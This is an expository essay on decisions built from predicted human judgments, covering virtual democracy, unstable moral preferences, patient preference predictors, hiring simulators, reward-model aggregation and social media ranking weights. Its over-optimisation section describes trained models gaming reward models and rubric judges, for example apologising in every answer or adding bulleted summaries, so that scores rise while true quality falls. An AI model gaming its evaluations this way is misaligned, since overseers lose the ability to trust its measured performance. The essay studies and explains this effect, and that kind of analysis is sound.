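Some researchers want to use predictions of people's opinions to make decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) defines virtual democracy as learning a model of each participant's preferences and feeding the predicted preferences into a voting rule. Participants answer questions once, and the system can then use their models to decide any number of new cases.

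The largest attempt used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, about 14 each, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They intended the system only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law did not settle what the car should do.

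Their method first describes each option by a list of features *x*, such as the number of victims and their ages. It then finds weights *β* for each voter, so that *β*·*x* is the score that voter gives the option. The predicted probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is

P(*x* preferred to *z*) = Φ(*β*·(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, but with separate weights for each person. The last steps are to combine the voters' models and pick the winner.

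The way the models are combined matters a lot, as a hypothetical hiring example shows. Applicant A has six years of sales experience and a three-year career gap, while Applicant B has four years and no gap. The weights come from three recruiters' past choices.

| | Weight per year of sales | Weight per year of gap | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 76% |
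| Recruiter 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Recruiter 3 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −2.4 | 1% |
| Average of the weights | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 34% |

A wins by two to one if each model casts one vote, but B wins if the firm averages the weights and uses the result as a single model.

Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights of the 1.3 million models because a car has no time to run them all in an emergency. They prove that with a single average model of this kind, the highest-scoring option is an acceptable winner under all the common voting rules. The choice of voting rule therefore hardly affects the outcome, although the earlier decision to average does.

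Averaging also gives more influence to people who choose consistently. The formula assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone's choices, so it has to give a very consistent person large weights. Recruiter 3's large weight on career gaps may only mean that she applies her rule without exceptions, not that she cares more about gaps than the others care about sales. Someone who often changes her mind gets small weights and has less effect on the average.

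*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* instead tests voting rules that keep the voters separate, treating a model of each country's Moral Machine answers as one voter. Proportionality means that over many decisions, a group with a tenth of the votes should get its way about a tenth of the time, whereas under simple majority voting it could lose every time. Simulations that flatten minority views would defeat the purpose of such rules.

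### Objections to using the votes

The Moral Machine's creators set out to describe what people prefer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the same data to decide what a machine ought to do, since a survey of preferences doesn't establish which choice is right. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that philosophers have not agreed on ethical principles after centuries of debate, so a machine that must choose needs some other basis. They also cite the argument that combining many people's views can be morally better than relying on one person, because individual mistakes cancel out. This holds for unrelated mistakes, but a prejudice that most voters share would remain in the combined result.

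The designers also have to choose which features the models use. If they leave out race, no voter's model can discriminate by race directly, even if the voter would. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving it out is itself an ethical choice, so the outcome no longer simply reflects the voters' preferences. Most people would welcome this exclusion, but it means that the designers settle some moral questions before anyone votes.

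### Sharing out food and kidneys

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied virtual democracy to a charity that passes donated food to organisations serving people in need. Food might go to the nearest organisation, which is easier for volunteer drivers, or to a poorer area further away. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped build a model of their own views. The models then voted on which organisation should receive each donation.

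*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident their models represented them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the models voted as the participants would have. The paper also reports a fairer process and a better distribution of food, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions. This is probably the best setting for virtual democracy, because similar decisions recur every day, a single mistake does limited harm, and the people affected can see how the system works and complain to someone they know.

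The stakes are higher in kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, but sometimes several sets help equally many. Noothigattu and colleagues describe work by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient and used the answers to set weights for breaking such ties. Because the weights only break ties, they never reduce the number of transplants.

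However, the weights measure how often people prefer a patient, not how strongly. If people prefer a younger patient to an older one 90% of the time, the younger patient's weight is nine times as large. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this does not make a transplant for the younger patient worth nine times as much to society. Each person might favor the younger patient only slightly. The software adds up the weights of the patients in each set, so mistaking popularity for social value can change who gets a kidney.

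### People who change their answers

Virtual democracy assumes that people have stable moral preferences for a model to learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs came up repeatedly in a different layout. In the second of two studies, which had 82 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial cases in the two studies, people departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time.

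Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). A model trained on only one of those occasions may have learned a choice she doesn't usually make.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, predictions generally got worse as the training answers got older.

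Some of these people may have been tired or had no settled view. Others may have improved their view by thinking about it. Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. This could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or had stopped reading carefully. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone, so they also need to ask people for their reasons. Until they know, they cannot say whether a model should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither.

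Instability in people's choices affects the result of a large vote less than it affects a prediction about one person. Suppose 53 of 100 voters usually favour patient A, and each voter departs from their usual choice 14% of the time. Patient A would fail to win a majority in nearly a third of repeated votes. With 10,000 voters divided in the same proportions, A would almost always win, because the random changes cancel out. The changes would not cancel out if everyone shifted in the same direction, for instance after a news story about a patient who died waiting.

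The same findings count against human decision makers, whose judgments also vary from day to day. A model can at least combine an official's answers from several days.

### Taking part and being predicted

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examines proposals to replace human participants with AI in research and product development. The main attractions are lower costs and more diverse data. The paper argues that the proposals conflict with the reasons for involving people, such as representing, including and understanding them.

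Someone who takes part in a decision can do more than answer questions. An applicant on a panel about hiring software might say that the firm should instead ask why so few carers apply. She might refuse to take part, or change her mind after hearing another panel member. A simulated applicant only answers what the firm asks. If the firm then announces that it has "consulted" carers, it takes credit for including them without giving them any influence. This objection is decider-based, because it would hold even if every predicted answer were correct.

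The objection applies more to some of the systems above than to others. A simulation built from demographic facts involves nobody from the group it is supposed to represent. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered questions for a study of how people make ethical decisions, and researchers only later treated them as voters. In *WeBuildAI*, people knew what their models were for and helped to build them. Such a model resembles a proxy, a person authorised to vote as someone else instructs. A member of a co-operative who can't attend every meeting may reasonably want one. For the model to keep a proxy's authority, the person it represents should be able to see how it voted, correct it and withdraw it.

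Defenders of virtual democracy can also reply that real participation is rarely the alternative. Nobody will assemble 50 people to discuss each delivery of surplus bread. Without the models, one employee decides, and the people affected have no part in that decision either. This is a good reply when there are too many decisions to hold a meeting about each one, but not when an organisation could easily ask people and uses the simulation to avoid hearing them.

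### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate the patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records.

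The case for such a tool starts with how often relatives are wrong about what a patient would choose. In a 2006 review of studies that asked patients and their chosen or legal representatives the same hypothetical questions, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that the representatives predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. A predictor would therefore be useful if it did better than an anxious relative, who may confuse the patient's wishes with her own, even if it didn't match the patient's own consistency. It could also spare the relative the feeling that she alone decided whether the patient should die.

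Park and colleagues' 73% agreement on an attitude survey doesn't show that a model would beat relatives' 68% on decisions about life support. Researchers would have to test the model and the relatives on the same patients and questions, and compare both with the simple rule of predicting the most common choice, which did almost as well as demographic prompts in the survey. A relative may also know something that no record contains, such as what the patient said last week after visiting a friend in intensive care.

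Instability is a harder problem here than in a vote, because there is only one person and no later answer to check. People can also change their minds about treatment once they are ill, so a model trained on a healthy person's opinions may predict what she used to want. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on both kidney studies, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc., which gives him an interest in this question. The kidney findings are unfavorable to such a business, so his interest is no reason to suspect that the instability is exaggerated.

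Even an accurate prediction would not settle who should have the final word if it differs from the relative's decision. A patient could settle this in advance. When she names a relative to decide for her, she could also state whether doctors may consult a model of her, which records it may use, and whether the relative may overrule it.

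## How decisions go wrong when they rest on simulated feedback

A simulator can match people's answers well in a test and still lead to bad decisions once an organisation relies on it. Some of these decisions result from how the organisation uses the predictions. Others result from problems in the human answers the simulator learned from, and those problems would remain if the organisation went back to human reviewers.

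### Over-optimisation

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants runs a chatbot that answers their questions. Recruiters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Polite answers tend to win, so the reward model gives extra points for an apology. This does little harm until the employer trains the chatbot to score higher on the reward model. The chatbot then apologises in every answer, even when an applicant only asks where to park. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

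Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model for a small reward model's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

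One way to push is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The measure of pressure is the KL divergence, which shows how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. For this method it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the gold score follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

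| Answers generated per question | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*).

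For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse among the unusual answers that optimisation finds. Random error doesn't explain the fall, because if the score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution with equal variance, true quality still rises on average by half as much as the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

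Later work has found the problem in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found it with AI judges that grade answers against a written rubric. They trained a model on medical questions using a cheap judge and checked its progress with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. Rubric criteria can be met without improving the answer. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organised" on every question by opening with a bulleted summary, regardless of the answer's content.

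An average success rate can also hide a worsening problem. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of simulated robots, found that overall success could rise while one specific failure became more common.

More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

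σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Once the number of labels limits the gain, the gain grows roughly with √ln *M*. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling that to 600,000 would add less than 3%. The experiments over that range fitted √ln *M* closely, although ln *M* fitted almost as well in some of them. Developers can also use the formula to decide when to stop, since it implies that *K* should grow only as fast as ln *M*.

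As a different remedy, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick was always rewarded. On science questions, ignoring about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Quality still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model did no better than stopping training early.

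*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic settings, because human evaluation is too expensive and slow to track a model throughout training. This evidence therefore relies largely on simulated feedback too, since the studies mostly show a weaker model's score diverging from a stronger model's. Human judgments would probably behave similarly, but the exact shape of the curve might differ.

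Human reviewers share this weakness to a lesser degree. Applicants write letters to please recruiters, and some tricks work. But nobody can test two million drafts on a recruiter, and a recruiter can start to discount apologies after reading the same one forty times, while a reward model keeps giving apologies high scores until someone retrains it.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Training on people's choices assumes that they had preferences to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. Such answers are non-attitudes, which people give on the spot without a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the data used to train chatbots contain many non-attitudes.

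PRISM and PluriHarms are two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale in which the same people rated identical or similar material more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs of ratings in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, because the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 to be "constructed preferences", which people form from whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

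People without a real view do limited harm when they answer at random, but they can reverse the result when they lean the same way. Suppose 100 recruiters compare two cover letters, and 60 of them have a real view, with 45 preferring A and 15 preferring B. If the other 40 choose at random, A still wins by about 65 to 35. But if all 40 pick B because it is shorter, B wins by 55 to 45, and the reward model learns to score B higher.

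There is some evidence of such a lean. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can rarely give two ratings 15 points apart. Consistent raters also aren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

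An organisation can look for non-attitudes by repeating a few questions, rewording some and changing the order of the options. It can also let people say they have no view. These checks won't reveal a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the organisation meant "informative".

Replacing the simulator with human reviewers would not solve this problem, because the reviewers themselves are sometimes unsure. But the simulator makes their uncertainty harder to see. A recruiter who rates the same letter 10 one week and 100 the next is visibly unsure, while a reward model trained on her ratings gives the letter the same score every time.

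### Rubrics that leave the winner open

An AI judge with a written rubric needs no such training data, but the rubric may not settle the case. In the earlier example, Applicant A has more sales experience and Applicant B has no career gap. If the rubric rewards sales experience and recent work but doesn't include weights for them, each applicant is better on one criterion. A judge that picks B has decided how much a career gap matters, and the firm may never notice that the rubric left that decision to the judge.

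Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this "silent value completion". To test for it, they told judges which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The judges could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they had to declare the result undetermined. The instructions banned inventing weights or counting which answer was better on more criteria.

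Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes when there was a clear winner or an exact tie. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two answers, 577 of these choices stayed the same. All 577 favoured the answer that had won more criteria, although the instructions had banned deciding that way.

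Reasoning largely solved this part of the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. It is less help when the rubric contains no rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicting pairs from their full text, each in both orders. It named no winners when it had the explicit rule. Without the rule it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of them it didn't state the assumption it needed. (The two versions of the test also asked for different output formats, which may account for some of the difference.)

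The remedy is to make the trade-off explicit or to leave the case undecided. Pan and colleagues tried both on HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons with four criteria and an overall choice. The strict rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons. They then assumed that each criterion deserves between 20% and 40% of the weight, which decided another 2.5%. The verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the cases decided by the strict rule and 3.9% of the newly decided ones. A firm that states its weights can at least measure how often the resulting verdicts contradict people's choices.

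Even a complete rule can give the wrong result when it is applied to someone else's scores. In another dataset, MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to a person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall choice only 0.6% of the time. When they used the other three people's average scores, it did so 28.8% of the time. An AI judge could therefore follow the head of recruitment's rubric perfectly and still reject people she would have interviewed.

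Human recruiters also weigh criteria without saying so, but employers usually hire them partly to make those judgments, and a colleague can ask a recruiter why she chose one applicant over another. Recruiters also differ in how they weigh the criteria, whereas a single simulated judge may apply the same unstated weighting to all 1,000 applicants.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose the employer's chatbot can mention only one benefit of the job, and five applicants say which of two they would rather hear about. The numbers below show how much each answer is worth to each applicant, on a common scale from 0 to 10. The reward model receives only each applicant's preference between the two answers.

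| | Pay | Parking | Flexible hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to each of applicants 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Worth to each of applicants 4 and 5, who are carers | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Average worth | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 80% | 30% | 40% |

Flexible hours are worth the most to applicants on average, but pay wins most comparisons. All five applicants prefer pay to parking, and three of the five prefer it to flexible hours, so pay wins an average of 80% of its comparisons. The reward model therefore gives pay the highest score, and the chatbot leaves out flexible hours, the one fact that would decide whether the two carers can take the job.

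Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. If every pair of options is compared equally often and each option can have its own score, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their average share of comparisons won, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Training adjusts each option's score until its average predicted share of wins matches its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the option that wins most often gets the highest score.

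One example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training the chatbot on their feedback slightly improves its answers for most students, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

As with the kidney weights, comparisons alone cannot show how strongly people feel. If the two carers valued flexible hours at 3, pay at 2 and parking at 1, they would make the same choices, but pay would have the highest average worth, 4.4 against 3.6. No training method could distinguish the two situations using these data. Favouring intense preferences is risky, though, because the people with the most extreme views may want something harmful, and anyone can exaggerate. Putting different people's feelings on one scale, as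 the table does, is also a value judgment.

The Borda count can overrule a majority too, depending on what else is on the list. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that near-copies of an option can change the result. If three clumsier versions of the flexible-hours answer are added, and everyone prefers the original to them, the original wins every comparison with its copies. Its share of wins rises to 76%, while the share for pay falls to 68%, so flexible hours wins even though nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident.

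Developers can also change the voting rule by accident. If they train only on the majority's choice for each pair, the scores follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many others each option beats. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that developers who mean to represent people's preferences sometimes remove outliers as if they were mistakes. In the table, that could mean removing the carers.

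Several remedies preserve information about how people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of their model, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes building a separate reward model for each person and combining the models with an explicit voting rule. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that collecting two comparisons per person instead of one can, under some conditions, reveal which groups of voters exist.

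Human panels also pool opinions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority votes among human annotators under-represented some social groups. A panel that only votes would treat the carers no better than the reward model does. If the panel meets first, a carer can explain that she can't take the job without flexible hours, and the other three may agree to go without hearing about pay. They can't have that discussion if their views are collected only as comparison data.

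### Learning from past reviewers

A simulator of the firm's recruiters learns from their past decisions, including the bad ones. If they interviewed 2 of the last 100 applicants with a career gap, an accurate simulator will reject nearly all such applicants. It may reject them even if half would have been good at the job, because the firm never learned how the 98 it didn't interview would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come back for trial.

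*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examines applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. In 2018 and 2019 the company interviewed 2,275 of 39,947 applicants, so it had no hiring outcome for 94% of them. The paper describes two common ways to train a screening tool on such records: predicting the recruiter's decision, or predicting who gets hired while counting everyone without an interview as a failure. Both methods use a recruiter's opinion of an applicant as a measure of the applicant's quality.

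They instead trained two tools only on applicants who had been interviewed, to predict whether the company would hire them. The first tool picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, while the second added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%, with a margin of error of 2 points for the first and 15 for the second, because the company has seen few people like the second. The tool with the bonus scores them at 12% and 25%, so it selects the second applicant for an interview and learns from the result.

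| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Tool that picks the best predictions | 4.2% | 32% |
| Tool with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Both tools chose people the company was more likely to hire, but the first cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The bonus reduced accuracy somewhat in the short run but gave the company a chance to correct its records.

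The hiring rates for the tools are estimates, since many of the applicants they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants who did. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that were missing from the records. To check, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners weren't detecting hidden quality. The measure of success is also a human decision, and the managers who chose whom to hire may have had their own biases.

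In other settings people do have extra information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may see things that the recorded data lack. If a judge released only the defendants who seemed reliable in court, their good behaviour would be weak evidence about defendants with similar files whom the judge detained. A simulator trained on the files would wrongly predict that the detained defendants would have behaved just as well.

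The recruiters fail in the same way, because the bias was theirs and they never saw the missing outcomes either. Among interviewed applicants, those the recruiters had seemed most likely to pick were no more likely to be hired than the rest. But the recruiters' inconsistency helped the company learn about some applicants whom most screeners would have rejected. A fairly lenient screener passed about 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one, so some of these people got an interview and the company found out how they did. A single simulator that applies the same standard to everybody would not provide this information, so an employer that uses one needs to interview some applicants it would reject, such as the one at rank 71.

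### When norms change

Li and colleagues point out that trying unfamiliar applicants becomes more valuable when the link between a person's record and their success is changing. Opinions about what should count can change too. Suppose 70% of the firm's recruiters counted a career gap against an applicant in 2026, when the firm trained its simulator, but only 30% would in 2029. If the firm tests the simulator on the recruiters' saved answers, its accuracy will be the same as it was at the start. The firm would need new human judgments to detect the change, but it bought the simulator so that it could stop collecting them.

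A tool can also change how the people it judges behave. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision maker who publishes a scoring model, applicants who respond to it, and outcomes that the decision maker sees only for the people it accepts. For example, once carers learn that employment gaps lower their score, some will describe those years as freelance work. Listed work then predicts less reliably who will stay, but the firm can see this only among the people it hires.

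There is little direct evidence that simulators fall behind people's norms. The closest is an experiment on what happens when models learn from other models' judgments instead of new human ones. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 2018 to 2023, then used it to review the 2024 papers. They trained successor models on the official 2024 reviews, the generated ones, or a mixture.

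The successor model trained only on official reviews gave a low rating of 3 in 20.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the one trained only on generated reviews. The second model gave more lukewarm ratings of 6, and its reviews of the same paper were about 11% more similar to each other. Much of the narrowing in ratings appeared when only a third of the training reviews were generated, so a modest share of model-written judgments may be enough to cause it. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.6% to 72.5% agreement with the official recommendations. A firm that monitored only agreement might not notice that low ratings were becoming less common.

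This shows opinions converging rather than norms changing over time, but it suggests that training the next model only on official reviews should remedy both. After such training, a model was about as varied whether or not its predecessor had learned partly from generated reviews.

People can also fall behind, and a recruiter who learned the job in 1995 may still apply the standards of that time. But unlike a simulator, human reviewers hear about new laws, argue with younger colleagues and have children or ageing parents of their own. When norms shift, reviewers start to disagree with one another, and a manager can see it. Norms can also get worse. If recruiters become harsher towards carers in a recession, a simulator trained earlier would treat carers better than the recruiters do, and someone at the firm has to decide which standard to keep.

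Fresh human judgments help only if people form them independently. Ho and colleagues call the conference's reviews "official" instead of "human" because some reviewers may have used a language model. Similarly, if the firm's recruiters see the simulator's output before giving their own answers, many of those answers may just repeat it.

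## Ranking systems that act on predicted human judgments

Social media feeds rely on predicted human responses on a far larger scale than hiring tools do. When someone opens Instagram, the software must order a few hundred posts too quickly to ask the viewer about each one, so it ranks them by how it predicts the viewer would respond. Search engines and fact-checking systems now use predicted judgments too, but people have different roles in them.

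### How a feed is ordered

Instagram's models predict several responses to each post, such as the chance that the viewer will like it, comment on it or share it. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, explain, the score of post *c* is a weighted sum of these predictions:

*s*(*c*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ(*c*).

Here *p*ⱼ is a predicted response and *w*ⱼ is its weight. (The real formula also multiplies some groups of terms.) Posts with higher scores appear first.

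X, formerly Twitter, uses the same kind of sum. Twitter's earlier published weights were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the reply weight as 5. The table applies both reply weights to two invented posts, counting only likes and replies.

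| | Holiday photo | Provocative question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.290 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 5 | 0.150 | 0.120 |

Changing the reply weight from the old value to the new one moves the photo above the question, although the predictions about the viewer stay the same. The order switches at a reply weight of 8.

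These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of times it happens. X's code gives a report to the moderators a weight of −234, which led people to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. But reports are so rare that they would barely affect a post's score without a large weight. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers the score by about 0.023, and a 5% chance of a like raises it by 0.025.

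### Who chooses the weights

On Instagram, software does most of the tuning of the ranking formula. It tries different weights on live users, measures the effect on a few main metrics chosen by people at the company, and uses the results to decide which weights to try next. Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users as the core measures of whether people visit and come back. Adding a new term to the formula requires only a configuration change, so engineers can release it within hours.

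In a September 2026 interview in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that its weights vary between people, and for the same person at different times. For example, a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easy to give, than on a television.

X often changes the weights it gives to predicted responses. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists five successive weights for a predicted "not interested" response, from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 a few months later. X has also built labels for posts written to attract replies, and a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that X has switched this on, but it shows a problem with rewarding replies, since people then write posts to provoke them.

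Users could choose the weights instead, although their feeds would still rely on predictions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants pick the values they wanted their feeds to promote, then reordered the posts in those feeds using a language model's estimate of how strongly each post expressed those values. The new order was uncorrelated with the original engagement-based order. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change.

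### Habits mistaken for opinions

A predicted like partly reflects the viewer's habits. On Instagram, the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer had liked posts in the past. Someone who likes nearly everything gets a high prediction for nearly every post, so those predictions give the ranking system little information about any particular post.

Instagram's remedy is to compare the prediction *p* with a baseline *b*, such as the viewer's usual rate of liking posts. One version adds the term

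*p* · σ(logit *p* − logit *b*),

where logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and σ converts the difference back into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one viewer likes 30% of posts and has a 33% chance of liking this one. The formula credits about 53% of the prediction. If another viewer likes only 1% of posts but has a 5% chance of liking this one, it credits about 84%. Likes therefore matter more, relative to other responses, in the second viewer's feed.

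Chen and colleagues also kept the original prediction, with its own weight, because likes from someone who likes posts habitually are still real. In live tests of six such terms, using both parts gave better estimates than either part alone in 11 of 13 comparisons. This makes better use of likes, but people also like posts out of politeness and watch videos they regret, so platforms that want a viewer's opinion have to ask for it.

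### Predicted survey answers

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it does get to predict everyone else's, as it explained in 2021 in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. These predictions are simulated feedback in the strict sense. YouTube checks them against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

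Facebook does something similar for Reels, its short videos. It asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, then trains a small model to predict their answers from the main ranking model's predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares this model with the rule it replaced.

| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
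| Correct predictions overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches the system identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

If both columns come from the same test, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests. Always predicting "no match" would then have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The new model is a clear improvement, but when it predicts that a video will match a viewer's interests, it is wrong more than a third of the time.

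In a live test with more than 10 million users, the system also increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. The survey results are the most reassuring because they come from viewers, not from the model designed to satisfy them.

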